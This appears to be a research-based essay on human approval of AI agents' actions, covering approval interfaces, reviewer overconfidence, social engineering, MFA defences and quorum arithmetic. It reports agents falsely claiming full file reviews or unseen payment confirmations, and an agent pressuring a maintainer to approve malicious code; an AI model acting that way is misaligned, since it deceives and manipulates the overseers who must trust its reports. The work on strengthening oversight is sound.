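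Suppose an agent asks to email a file to an auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the email tool and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. But approving it would send the auditor data that the user had said not to send. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

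Cumulative violations weaken one argument for a single approver, which is that someone who sees every request may notice a pattern across them. In this example, the decisive step was copying rows from one file to another, which many gates would allow without human approval. The approver would then never see that step and, even with a perfect memory, could not connect it to the final request.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display could solve this. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval interfaces, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected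 them in a statement above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The statement did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
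| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Assembled consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 100.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The rate of unsafe approvals fell further, from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent, when the evidence was also assembled into an account, but this effect is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated reduction is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether the evidence was assembled or only shown. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such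 a chain.

### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Evidence helps only if people know which evidence to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained an error that the check did not detect in the other two. The researchers warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

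Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the program again or asking the agent about it, but many of these efforts could not have exposed the error. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could miss this, and so could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should come to zero.

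Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the reviews failed. In 40 cases participants tested something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the result could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases and misread the evidence in the other five. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised, and fixed two more without a targeted test.

Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved just six people. The detection rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

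Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect, almost four times the 90 seconds allowed in the worked example. However, reviewing a function takes longer than reviewing most payments, and participants could repair the code as well as reject it. Their confidence is a problem for any company that relies on its approver to ask for help when unsure.

### Displays that raise confidence

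A better display of the agent's work can increase this overconfidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's trace, its record of steps and reasoning, was long and repetitive, and people missed small errors that changed the result. For example, when the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth ticket price, it often estimated one, and only half of the participants who got an estimate noticed.

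The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between kinds of summary. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An approver may likewise accept a payment because "matched invoice to order, checked supplier, prepared transfer" is what a careful clerk would do, without noticing that the agent matched the invoice to the wrong order.

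In the last study, the researchers combined the requirements list with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 per cent with the new design and 73 per cent with the old. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old. The study had only 12 participants, so even the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in false confidence was only just statistically significant.

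The new design marked completed requirements with a green tick. The researchers placed the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as complete still got one. Hossain and colleagues tested an assembled account that did not rely on the agent's description, and their participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the plain log. The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that the source of the information explains the contrast, but there are other reasons to think the source matters.

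### A record that the agent did not write

Agents often describe their own work inaccurately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with a log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

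Agents can also make false reports about payments. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a "Pay" button and reported seeing a payment confirmation that the browser had never shown. It then created real calendar entries for a booking it had never seen confirmed. An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. The next section covers intentional deception.

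People know that agents' accounts of their actions can be wrong, but they rely on those accounts anyway. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6 per cent of 115 practitioners had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing, although 73 per cent believed they fully understood how agents behaved. Many of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants ordered food through an agent whose log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

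An approver therefore needs a record from software that the agent cannot alter. For a payment, the software would read the amount and account number from the call itself and compare them with the company's supplier list, instead of displaying the agent's summary. It also matters where the software takes the record, because what the agent asked for may differ from what the payment system receives. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes five stages on the path of an agent's call, any of which may change it, and the agent's own log does not show what each stage received. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying an approval to the exact details that the person reviewed, and checking again if those details change.

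Hossain and colleagues' system records each call and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a separate test without human reviewers, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six. When the researchers removed part of the record, the share of cumulative violations it flagged fell from 86 to 64 per cent. A wrong statement from the system could mislead an approver who trusts it, and the researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice such errors. Even an accurate record of a transfer cannot show that the invoice behind it was genuine.

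### What more information costs

Hossain's figures allow a rough estimate of how many unsafe requests reviewers would catch if companies showed them more. Participants in the study had time to answer and were free to refuse, so the results cover the other three premises together: attention, understanding and resistance to deception. If being on time and being free to refuse each hold with probability 0.9, as before, reviewers would catch about 36 per cent of unsafe requests with the short description, 55 per cent with the full log and 61 per cent with the assembled account. Even the highest of these rates is only just above the 59 per cent that the worked example started with.

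Time is not the main obstacle. At the median speeds, 240 decisions would take a little over an hour with the short description and about two and a half hours with the full log, well within the six hours the company has budgeted. (The true totals would be higher, because a few slow decisions add more to the total than a median reflects.)

Effort is a bigger concern. The workload score rose from 27 with the short description to 44 with the log, and assembling the evidence reduced it by only about one point. Participants gave these scores after 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, but the company's approver would work at nearly the same pace for eight hours. Nobody has measured how the richer interfaces perform at the end of such a day. If the extra reading tires people sooner, some of the benefit will disappear.

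More information also led people to refuse more safe requests, from 8.3 per cent with the short description to 14.2 per cent with the assembled account. At those rates, the company's approver would stop 1.5 dangerous requests a day instead of 0.9, but would also refuse about 34 safe ones instead of 20. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous requests are large frauds. Both sets of figures are probably too high for a real queue, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who see that many bad requests become suspicious.

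The evidence supports showing approvers more than a bare command, but what they see matters as much as how much they see. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that products increasingly display raw traces and file changes, but that this visibility alone does not produce effective oversight. It recommends showing how the agent's behaviour relates to what the user asked for. Explanations are not a safe substitute for evidence the approver can check, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

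### One approver, several fields

No display can give an approver all the knowledge needed to judge a request. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Subject knowledge seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

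The company's approver handles payments, customer records and server commands. Suppose dangerous requests are spread evenly across the three fields, and the approver is an expert in one and a beginner in the others. At the Python rates, the approver would catch about 30 per cent of them, while three experts, each handling their own field, would catch 57 per cent. The real gap could be larger or smaller, but averaging across fields will hide it. An approver with an excellent record on invoices may catch almost no dangerous server commands.

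Some of the developers in Dhanorkar's study trusted the agent more, not less, when they lacked the knowledge to check its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

One person can realistically be an expert in the company's own rules, such as who may receive money, which data may leave and what nobody may delete without a backup. The approver can apply those rules to requests from any field, provided each request shows the colleague's original instruction and reliable software describes the action's effect in ordinary words. A finance manager could then judge a request to delete the live customer database, but would struggle to judge even a plainly worded request to change the order in which two servers restart, because the danger depends on how the servers work.

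## Social engineering of the approver

Social engineering means getting a person to misuse authority they legitimately hold, for example by persuading an approver to pay the wrong account. It differs from a technical intrusion, in which a fraudster breaks into the payment system and changes the account number, and from an honest error, in which an approver misreads a genuine invoice without anyone trying to cause the mistake.

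Defences that keep intruders out of a system do little to stop them from persuading the people who use it. In early 2024, fraudsters deceived an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. "None of our systems were compromised," Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025).

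The worked example assigns a fixed probability of 0.9 to the fourth premise, resistance to deception. That is generous, because a deceiver can choose when to act, adjust the story and try again.

### Why one known approver attracts attacks

In a single-approver design, only one person can release a payment, so an attacker who knows who that is can spend weeks learning whom the approver reports to, which suppliers they trust and when they are busiest.

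Having one approver also helps the defender, who has only one person to equip and train. Adding people who can each approve alone would make an attack more likely to succeed. If an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of deceiving any one approver, trying 20 in turn would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. A single approver is still a weakness, because nobody else can refuse once the attacker has deceived that person.

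### Five kinds of pressure

| Pressure | Effect on the approver |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The request keeps coming back until the approver accepts it by mistake or to make it stop |
| Urgency | A deadline seems to leave no time for checks |
| Impersonation | The request seems to come from someone entitled to make it |
| False consensus | Several people seem to agree, so objecting feels unreasonable |
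| Long-built trust | Months of good work make it seem unnecessary to check the next piece closely |

In 2022, an attacker breached the ride-hailing company Uber by repeatedly trying to log in to a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools, including one the finance team used to manage invoices. The contractor was the sole approver only for their own account, but one acceptance let the attacker in despite all the earlier refusals.

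Fraudsters used impersonation and false consensus to pressure an employee at Arup. The employee joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) reports that, according to police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee had doubts beforehand, but China Daily (2024) reports that seeing familiar faces eased them. The colleagues on the call seemed to provide a second opinion, but the same fraudsters controlled all of them.

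The attack on xz Utils, a widely used set of free tools for compressing files, took more than two years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs it from public messages. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The next spring, other accounts began complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand over to a new maintainer. These accounts were probably fake, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online. Collin pushed back but was already short of time, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden back door that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux computers.

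In this case, the overloaded approver tried the obvious remedy of sharing the work, which gave the attacker control. Checking the attacker's record might not have helped, because their early contributions seem to have been sound. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such attackers are still hard to distinguish from enthusiastic genuine contributors.

### Whether vigilance is enough

People do stop some of these attempts. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, urging it to make the sender a maintainer of one project. The foundation noticed the pattern and gave nobody access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026 an AI agent the institute was testing tried to pressure a software maintainer into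 approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

AISI credits human review with helping to prevent harm, but adds that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It warns that vigilance may not reliably stop a more capable agent. Counting successes can also overstate how well review works, because a refused attempt is easy to recognise afterwards, while a successful deception may look like an ordinary approval for months.

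*How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*, an analysis by Cisco's Talos security researchers, covers 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024 that sent people fraudulent requests to approve a login. Users accepted 5 per cent. If an approver had a 95 per cent chance of resisting each attack, independently of the others, they would have only about an even chance of resisting 14 in a row.

Even the 95 per cent is only partly due to vigilance. The most common reason an attack failed was that the user did not respond within 60 seconds and the gate, which was fail-closed, let the request expire. Some of these users may have been suspicious, but others may never have seen the prompt.

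Looking more closely may not help an approver spot a good imitation. *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports that people correctly identify deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent if half the examples were fake.

Many people also fail to act on warnings. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), only about 20 per cent of participants changed their password after a notice about a malicious login, though some may not have cared because the accounts were of little value. The paper also argues that it is unfair to expect users to know whether a login is genuine when the service, which holds their whole login history, cannot tell. A company makes a similar demand when it expects an approver to recognise a fake invoice that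 its software cannot.

### What phishing training achieves

If ordinary vigilance is too weak, an organisation might try to strengthen it with training. Most of the evidence on such training concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers send staff imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

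*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The employees received imitation phishing emails about once a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message with no training.

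Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The hospital's separate annual security course made no detectable difference, as people who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it a year earlier.

The content of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 3 per cent of employees in any group clicked on a false request to reset an email password, while around 30 per cent in every group clicked on a false notice about vacation policy. Since attackers choose the message, they can easily cancel out a small gain from training. Over the whole trial, more than 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once.

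The training may have failed partly because people didn't read it. Over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who finished an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests than assigned employees who didn't finish it, but people who complete a voluntary exercise may be more careful to begin with.

An earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found signs that voluntary training did harm. In the group offered it after a mistake, 801 people clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group not offered it.

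*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that continuous training with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52 per cent within six to eight months. Its design did not fully rule out other explanations. In the hospital results, failure rates ranged from under 3 to about 30 per cent depending on the email, so a change in the emails could easily produce a fall of that size.

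Who the approver is may matter more than what training they get. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not. After adjusting for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that clicking and being shown the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most repeat clicking to the lasting differences, though at the top of that range these would explain only about a third of the 11-point gap.

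A large organisation can tolerate a few people who are easy to deceive if none of them can do much damage alone, but a company with one approver can't tolerate an approver who is easy to deceive. It therefore has good reason to test candidates with planted requests before appointing one. The phishing results are only a rough guide to how an approver would do, because hospital staff read email between other tasks, whereas an approver's job is to judge requests. Clicking a link also takes less thought than releasing a large payment.

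### Number matching and phishing-resistant credentials

Some defences work even if the approver notices nothing wrong. One for login prompts is number matching, in which the user must type a number shown on the login screen into a phone app instead of just pressing "approve". *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains why this makes repeated requests less effective. A user who isn't logging in doesn't see the login screen and so doesn't know the number. Each request also has a new number, so sending hundreds gains the attacker nothing.

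The evidence that number matching works comes mainly from a company that sells it. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. It also reports that, in Microsoft's studies of its own customers, number matching "eliminated" repeated-request attacks when combined with a display of the login's location and application. Weinert, who worked at Microsoft, gives no sample size and does not separate the effects of the two features. The mechanism makes a large effect plausible, but an attacker can still get in by persuading the user to enter a number supplied in a message or phone call.

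CISA treats number matching as an interim measure and urges organisations to adopt phishing-resistant credentials. A common example is a physical security key, which uses cryptography to respond only to the genuine website. If the approver tries to log in to a copy of the site, the attacker gets nothing they can reuse on the real one. Organisations also have to protect the procedure for replacing lost keys, because Cisco Talos has seen attackers persuade IT staff to register new devices for them.

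In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) studied 2,559 people at a Californian university and found that approving an ordinary login prompt added nearly eight seconds on average. If the company in the worked example required such a confirmation for each of its 240 daily requests, the approver would spend about 32 minutes a day on confirmations. About 44 per cent of survey respondents had experienced at least one failed login, and an approver who is locked out cannot approve requests.

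These measures stop someone else from posing as the approver. They would not have prevented the Arup fraud, where the real employee authorised the transfers, or the xz Utils backdoor, where Jia Tan had genuine access.

A company could adapt number matching to agents' requests. When a colleague gives an agent a task, the software could show the colleague a number that the approver must get from them before approving a large payment. This would confirm that someone at the company had asked for the work, but it would not expose a false invoice, because a colleague can ask an agent to pay one in good faith.

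### Limits on repeated requests

Capping the number of requests is a simpler answer to repetition, but the Cisco Talos figures suggest that it helps only partly. Most users who accepted a fraudulent request had received between one and five, and very few had received 20 to 50, so a limit of five would not stop most of the successful attacks.

Timing may explain why so few requests were enough. In the United States, fraudulent prompts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people log in and expect a prompt. An approver who handles 30 agent requests an hour expects prompts all day.

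A cap on resubmissions is still worthwhile where an agent can resubmit an action after a refusal. If an approver has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous request each time, and each decision is independent, the chance of refusing it ten times in a row is 35 per cent. In practice, the approver may remember the request and refuse it more readily, or may get tired of arguing and approve it.

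Refusals can also help detect attacks. CISA recommends that users report login requests they have denied and that security staff investigate, since the prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password. In the worked example, the software could block any close copy of a refused action and alert someone other than the approver. The attacker would then get one attempt before a second person investigated. The software would have to compare what the actions do, because an agent can easily reword its explanation.

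### Call-backs through a known channel

In a call-back, the approver checks a request by phoning the person who supposedly made it, using a number from the company's own records rather than one in the suspicious message, which the attacker may answer. The approver then doesn't have to judge whether a face or voice is real. At Arup, a call to the chief financial officer's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud, however convincing the video was.

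The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the legislature in June 2024, says police recommend a phone call when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording. Police also suggest asking the person on a video call to turn their head, or testing them with questions. These tests should expose a pre-recorded video like the one in the Arup case, but they offer less protection against a fake that responds live. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. It was not very convincing, but fraudsters have more time to practise.

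ThePrint, an Indian news site, lists call-backs to previously verified numbers among emerging good practices. Neither ThePrint nor the police give a success rate, so the only support for call-backs is the reasoning behind them and the frauds they would probably have stopped.

The main weakness is that the approver has to make the phone call. An approver who calls only when suspicious still relies on vigilance, and the Arup employee's suspicions faded before the money left. It is safer to require a call for certain kinds of action, such as any payment to a new or changed account, and have the software hold the payment until the approver records whom they reached. A dishonest or hurried approver could still invent the record, though the phone system's log would make that easier to detect.

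Suppose 6 of the 240 daily requests involve a new or changed account and each call takes five minutes. The calls would take half an hour of the approver's two free hours a day, whereas calling about every request would take 20 hours. Suppose also that five of the week's ten dangerous requests are payments to such accounts. At an assumed success rate of 90 per cent, call-backs would stop four or five of them. The approver alone, at the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, would stop fewer than one. Call-backs would not stop the other five dangerous requests, such as destructive server commands.

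### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays an action after the approver has accepted it, so that someone can still cancel it. It is meant to counter a false sense of urgency, which Ginn and Arasaratnam list among the warning signs of an attempted takeover, especially when it pushes a maintainer to review less thoroughly or skip a control. If every payment to a new account waits two days, however urgent the request seems, an attacker gains much less by hurrying the approver.

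There seem to be no trials of waiting periods for approvals, but the end of the xz attack illustrates how a waiting period can help. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora usually put new software in test versions before a stable release. The compromised xz Utils had reached some of these test versions when Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, found the back door and made it public on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first compromised release. The delay helped because thousands of people were using the test versions and one of them investigated something odd. An extra month in which only Collin had the code might not have helped.

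A company has to let somebody besides the approver see a pending action. When a supplier's account number changes, for example, the software could notify the supplier at the contact address already on file and hold the first payment for two days. A supplier who never asked for the change would then have time to object.

Some actions are too urgent to wait, but an attacker will claim that theirs is too. The company can limit this by deciding in advance which kinds of action may skip the wait, such as disconnecting a server during a break-in, and by not letting anyone exempt a payment just because the requester says it is urgent.

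## Quorum: requiring more than one approval

Call-backs and waiting periods give someone besides the approver a chance to object, while a quorum requires a second person to agree before the action can go ahead. Under a k-of-n rule, the software runs an action only if at least k of n named people approve it. A single-approver design is therefore one-of-one, and a company that requires two approvals from its three approvers has a two-of-three quorum.

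A sequence of sign-offs is formally a quorum too. If a team leader, then a finance manager, then a director must all approve a request, the quorum is three of three. But the manager and the director know that someone has already said yes, so they may check less carefully.

A quorum also differs from a veto rule, under which any one person's refusal blocks the action. In a two-of-three quorum nobody has a veto, because the action can proceed with two approvals even if the third person refuses. An approver's silence counts as a missing approval under a quorum, while a pure veto rule lets the action run unless somebody objects.

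### The arithmetic for independent approvers

Suppose each approver wrongly approves a dangerous request with probability 0.2, wrongly refuses a safe one with probability 0.1 and is available with probability 0.9. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one approver's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Two approvers then both accept a dangerous request with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With three approvers and two approvals required, the request gets through if all three accept it (probability 0.008) or exactly two do. There are three possible pairs, each with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the total is 0.008 + 3 × 0.032 = 0.104. The same method gives the other figures below. The two error columns assume that everyone is present.

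| Rule | Dangerous request approved | Safe request refused | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Two of two | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.972 |

Requiring two of two approvers gives the best protection, but almost a fifth of the time one of them is away and nothing can go ahead. Requiring two of three does better than a single approver in every column, so it looks like an easy choice.

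That advantage depends on how good the approvers are. If each wrongly approves with probability e, a two-of-three quorum wrongly approves with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is lower than e only when e is below one half. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, so their e was about 0.86. Three such approvers under a two-of-three rule would stop only about 5 per cent, because two people who miss the danger outvote the one who sees it.

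If two such approvers both had to approve each request, the catch rate would rise to 1 − 0.864², or about 25 per cent. In the worked example, they would stop two or three of the week's ten dangerous requests instead of one or two. Reaching 95 per cent would require unanimous approval from 21 approvers.

### Errors that approvers share

Even these figures are optimistic, because people who review the same request tend to make the same mistakes. They may have the same training, trust the same supplier or rely on the same misleading summary.

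Approvers who never speak to each other can still have correlated errors, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of all dangerous requests are so obvious that nobody approves them, and each approver accepts the other half with probability 0.4. Each person's average error rate is still 0.2, but two approvers both accept 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 of the dangerous requests, twice the 0.04 expected if their errors were independent. A two-of-three quorum would approve 17.6 per cent of them, hardly better than one person's 20 per cent. In general, the probability that two approvers both err is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate across requests. Real differences in difficulty can be large, as they were among the silent coding defects that Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

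Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for linked errors, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, put all five into one formula. If k is the probability that the second action fails when nothing links it to the first, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then

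P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

For two approvers with k = 0.2, the levels work out as follows:

| Dependence | a | Second approver errs if the first has | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

High dependence between the approvers triples the error of the two-of-two quorum, from 0.04 to 0.12. If both are as inattentive as the testers, it lowers their joint catch rate from 25 to about 19 per cent.

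These levels are conventions rather than measurements. Yang and Park note that THERP's handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet practitioners have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results don't apply directly to two approvers.

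A company can use planted requests to estimate the dependence between its approvers. Suppose Ana misses 10 of 50, Ben misses 6 of those same 10, and Ben's miss rate when nothing links the two reviews is 20 per cent. If their errors were independent, Ben would miss about 2 of the 10. Solving the formula for *a* gives (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5, which is high dependence. The estimate is rough because there are so few shared misses, but it would show that the second approval catches far fewer of Ana's misses than an independent one would.

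### Full double review adds no capacity

If two people each review all 240 requests in the worked example, the company pays for 12 hours of review a day instead of six. Each still gets 30 requests an hour and can decide only 40, so the pair can handle no more requests than one person could.

Requiring a second approval also makes waits longer, because every request has to wait for the slower reviewer. Under the assumptions of the earlier queue formula, with both people reviewing in parallel, the mean wait at 30 requests an hour rises from 6 minutes to about 8.4. Adding a second approver doesn't relieve approval fatigue either, since each person sees as many prompts as before.

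A quorum takes much less reviewer time if it covers only a few kinds of action. A second review of the six daily payments to new or changed accounts would take nine minutes a day.

### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it, especially when the drug is dangerous. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the details without help from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as by reading out the dose and asking the second to agree.

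For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always complied. But 92.5 per cent of these doses got a primed check and only 36, or 1 per cent, got an independent one. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that primed checks achieve little. There were too few independent checks to learn much about their effect.

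Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses. Perhaps they asked for help when something seemed wrong, which gave the second nurse a reason to look properly. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful generally. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so the hospital was spending a lot of nursing time on a routine with no clear benefit.

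Other studies don't settle whether double checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower with double checks. Another measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy.

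The remaining good study was a simulation in which researchers planted two errors and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give either a drug that required a double check or one that did not. With double checks, nurses caught the wrong dose 33 per cent of the time and the wrong drug 100 per cent of the time. With single checks, they caught them 9 and 54 per cent of the time. If two nurses checked independently at the single-check rates, they would catch 17 and 79 per cent, so the gains were larger than a second independent check should produce. But the samples were small, and the double-check group gave insulin while the other group gave a different drug. Nurses may take special care with insulin whatever the policy.

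The review also describes how checks lose their value. Two nurses may each leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. In one study of 2,000 doses at a children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90 per cent of the time but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. The calculation is the step where the second person has to think and not just look. Staff in a simulation exercise, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

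Nurses skip double checks partly because of their working conditions. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free second nurse among the reasons. It advises hospitals to require double checks only in higher-risk situations and to provide the staff to do them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously.

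That seems a fair reading of weak evidence. Approval software can enforce independence more easily than staff on a busy ward can. It can hide Ana's decision and comments until Ben has decided. It can also prompt Ben to look up the supplier's account number and type it in, so that a mismatch shows up even if he would otherwise have just glanced at the screen and agreed.

### Pairs and automation bias

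A partner might make people more alert or tempt them to relax. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that pairs were as likely as individuals to rely too much on an automated aid.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In a simple flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

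On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. If two people had erred independently at those rates, pairs would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help with the missed events.

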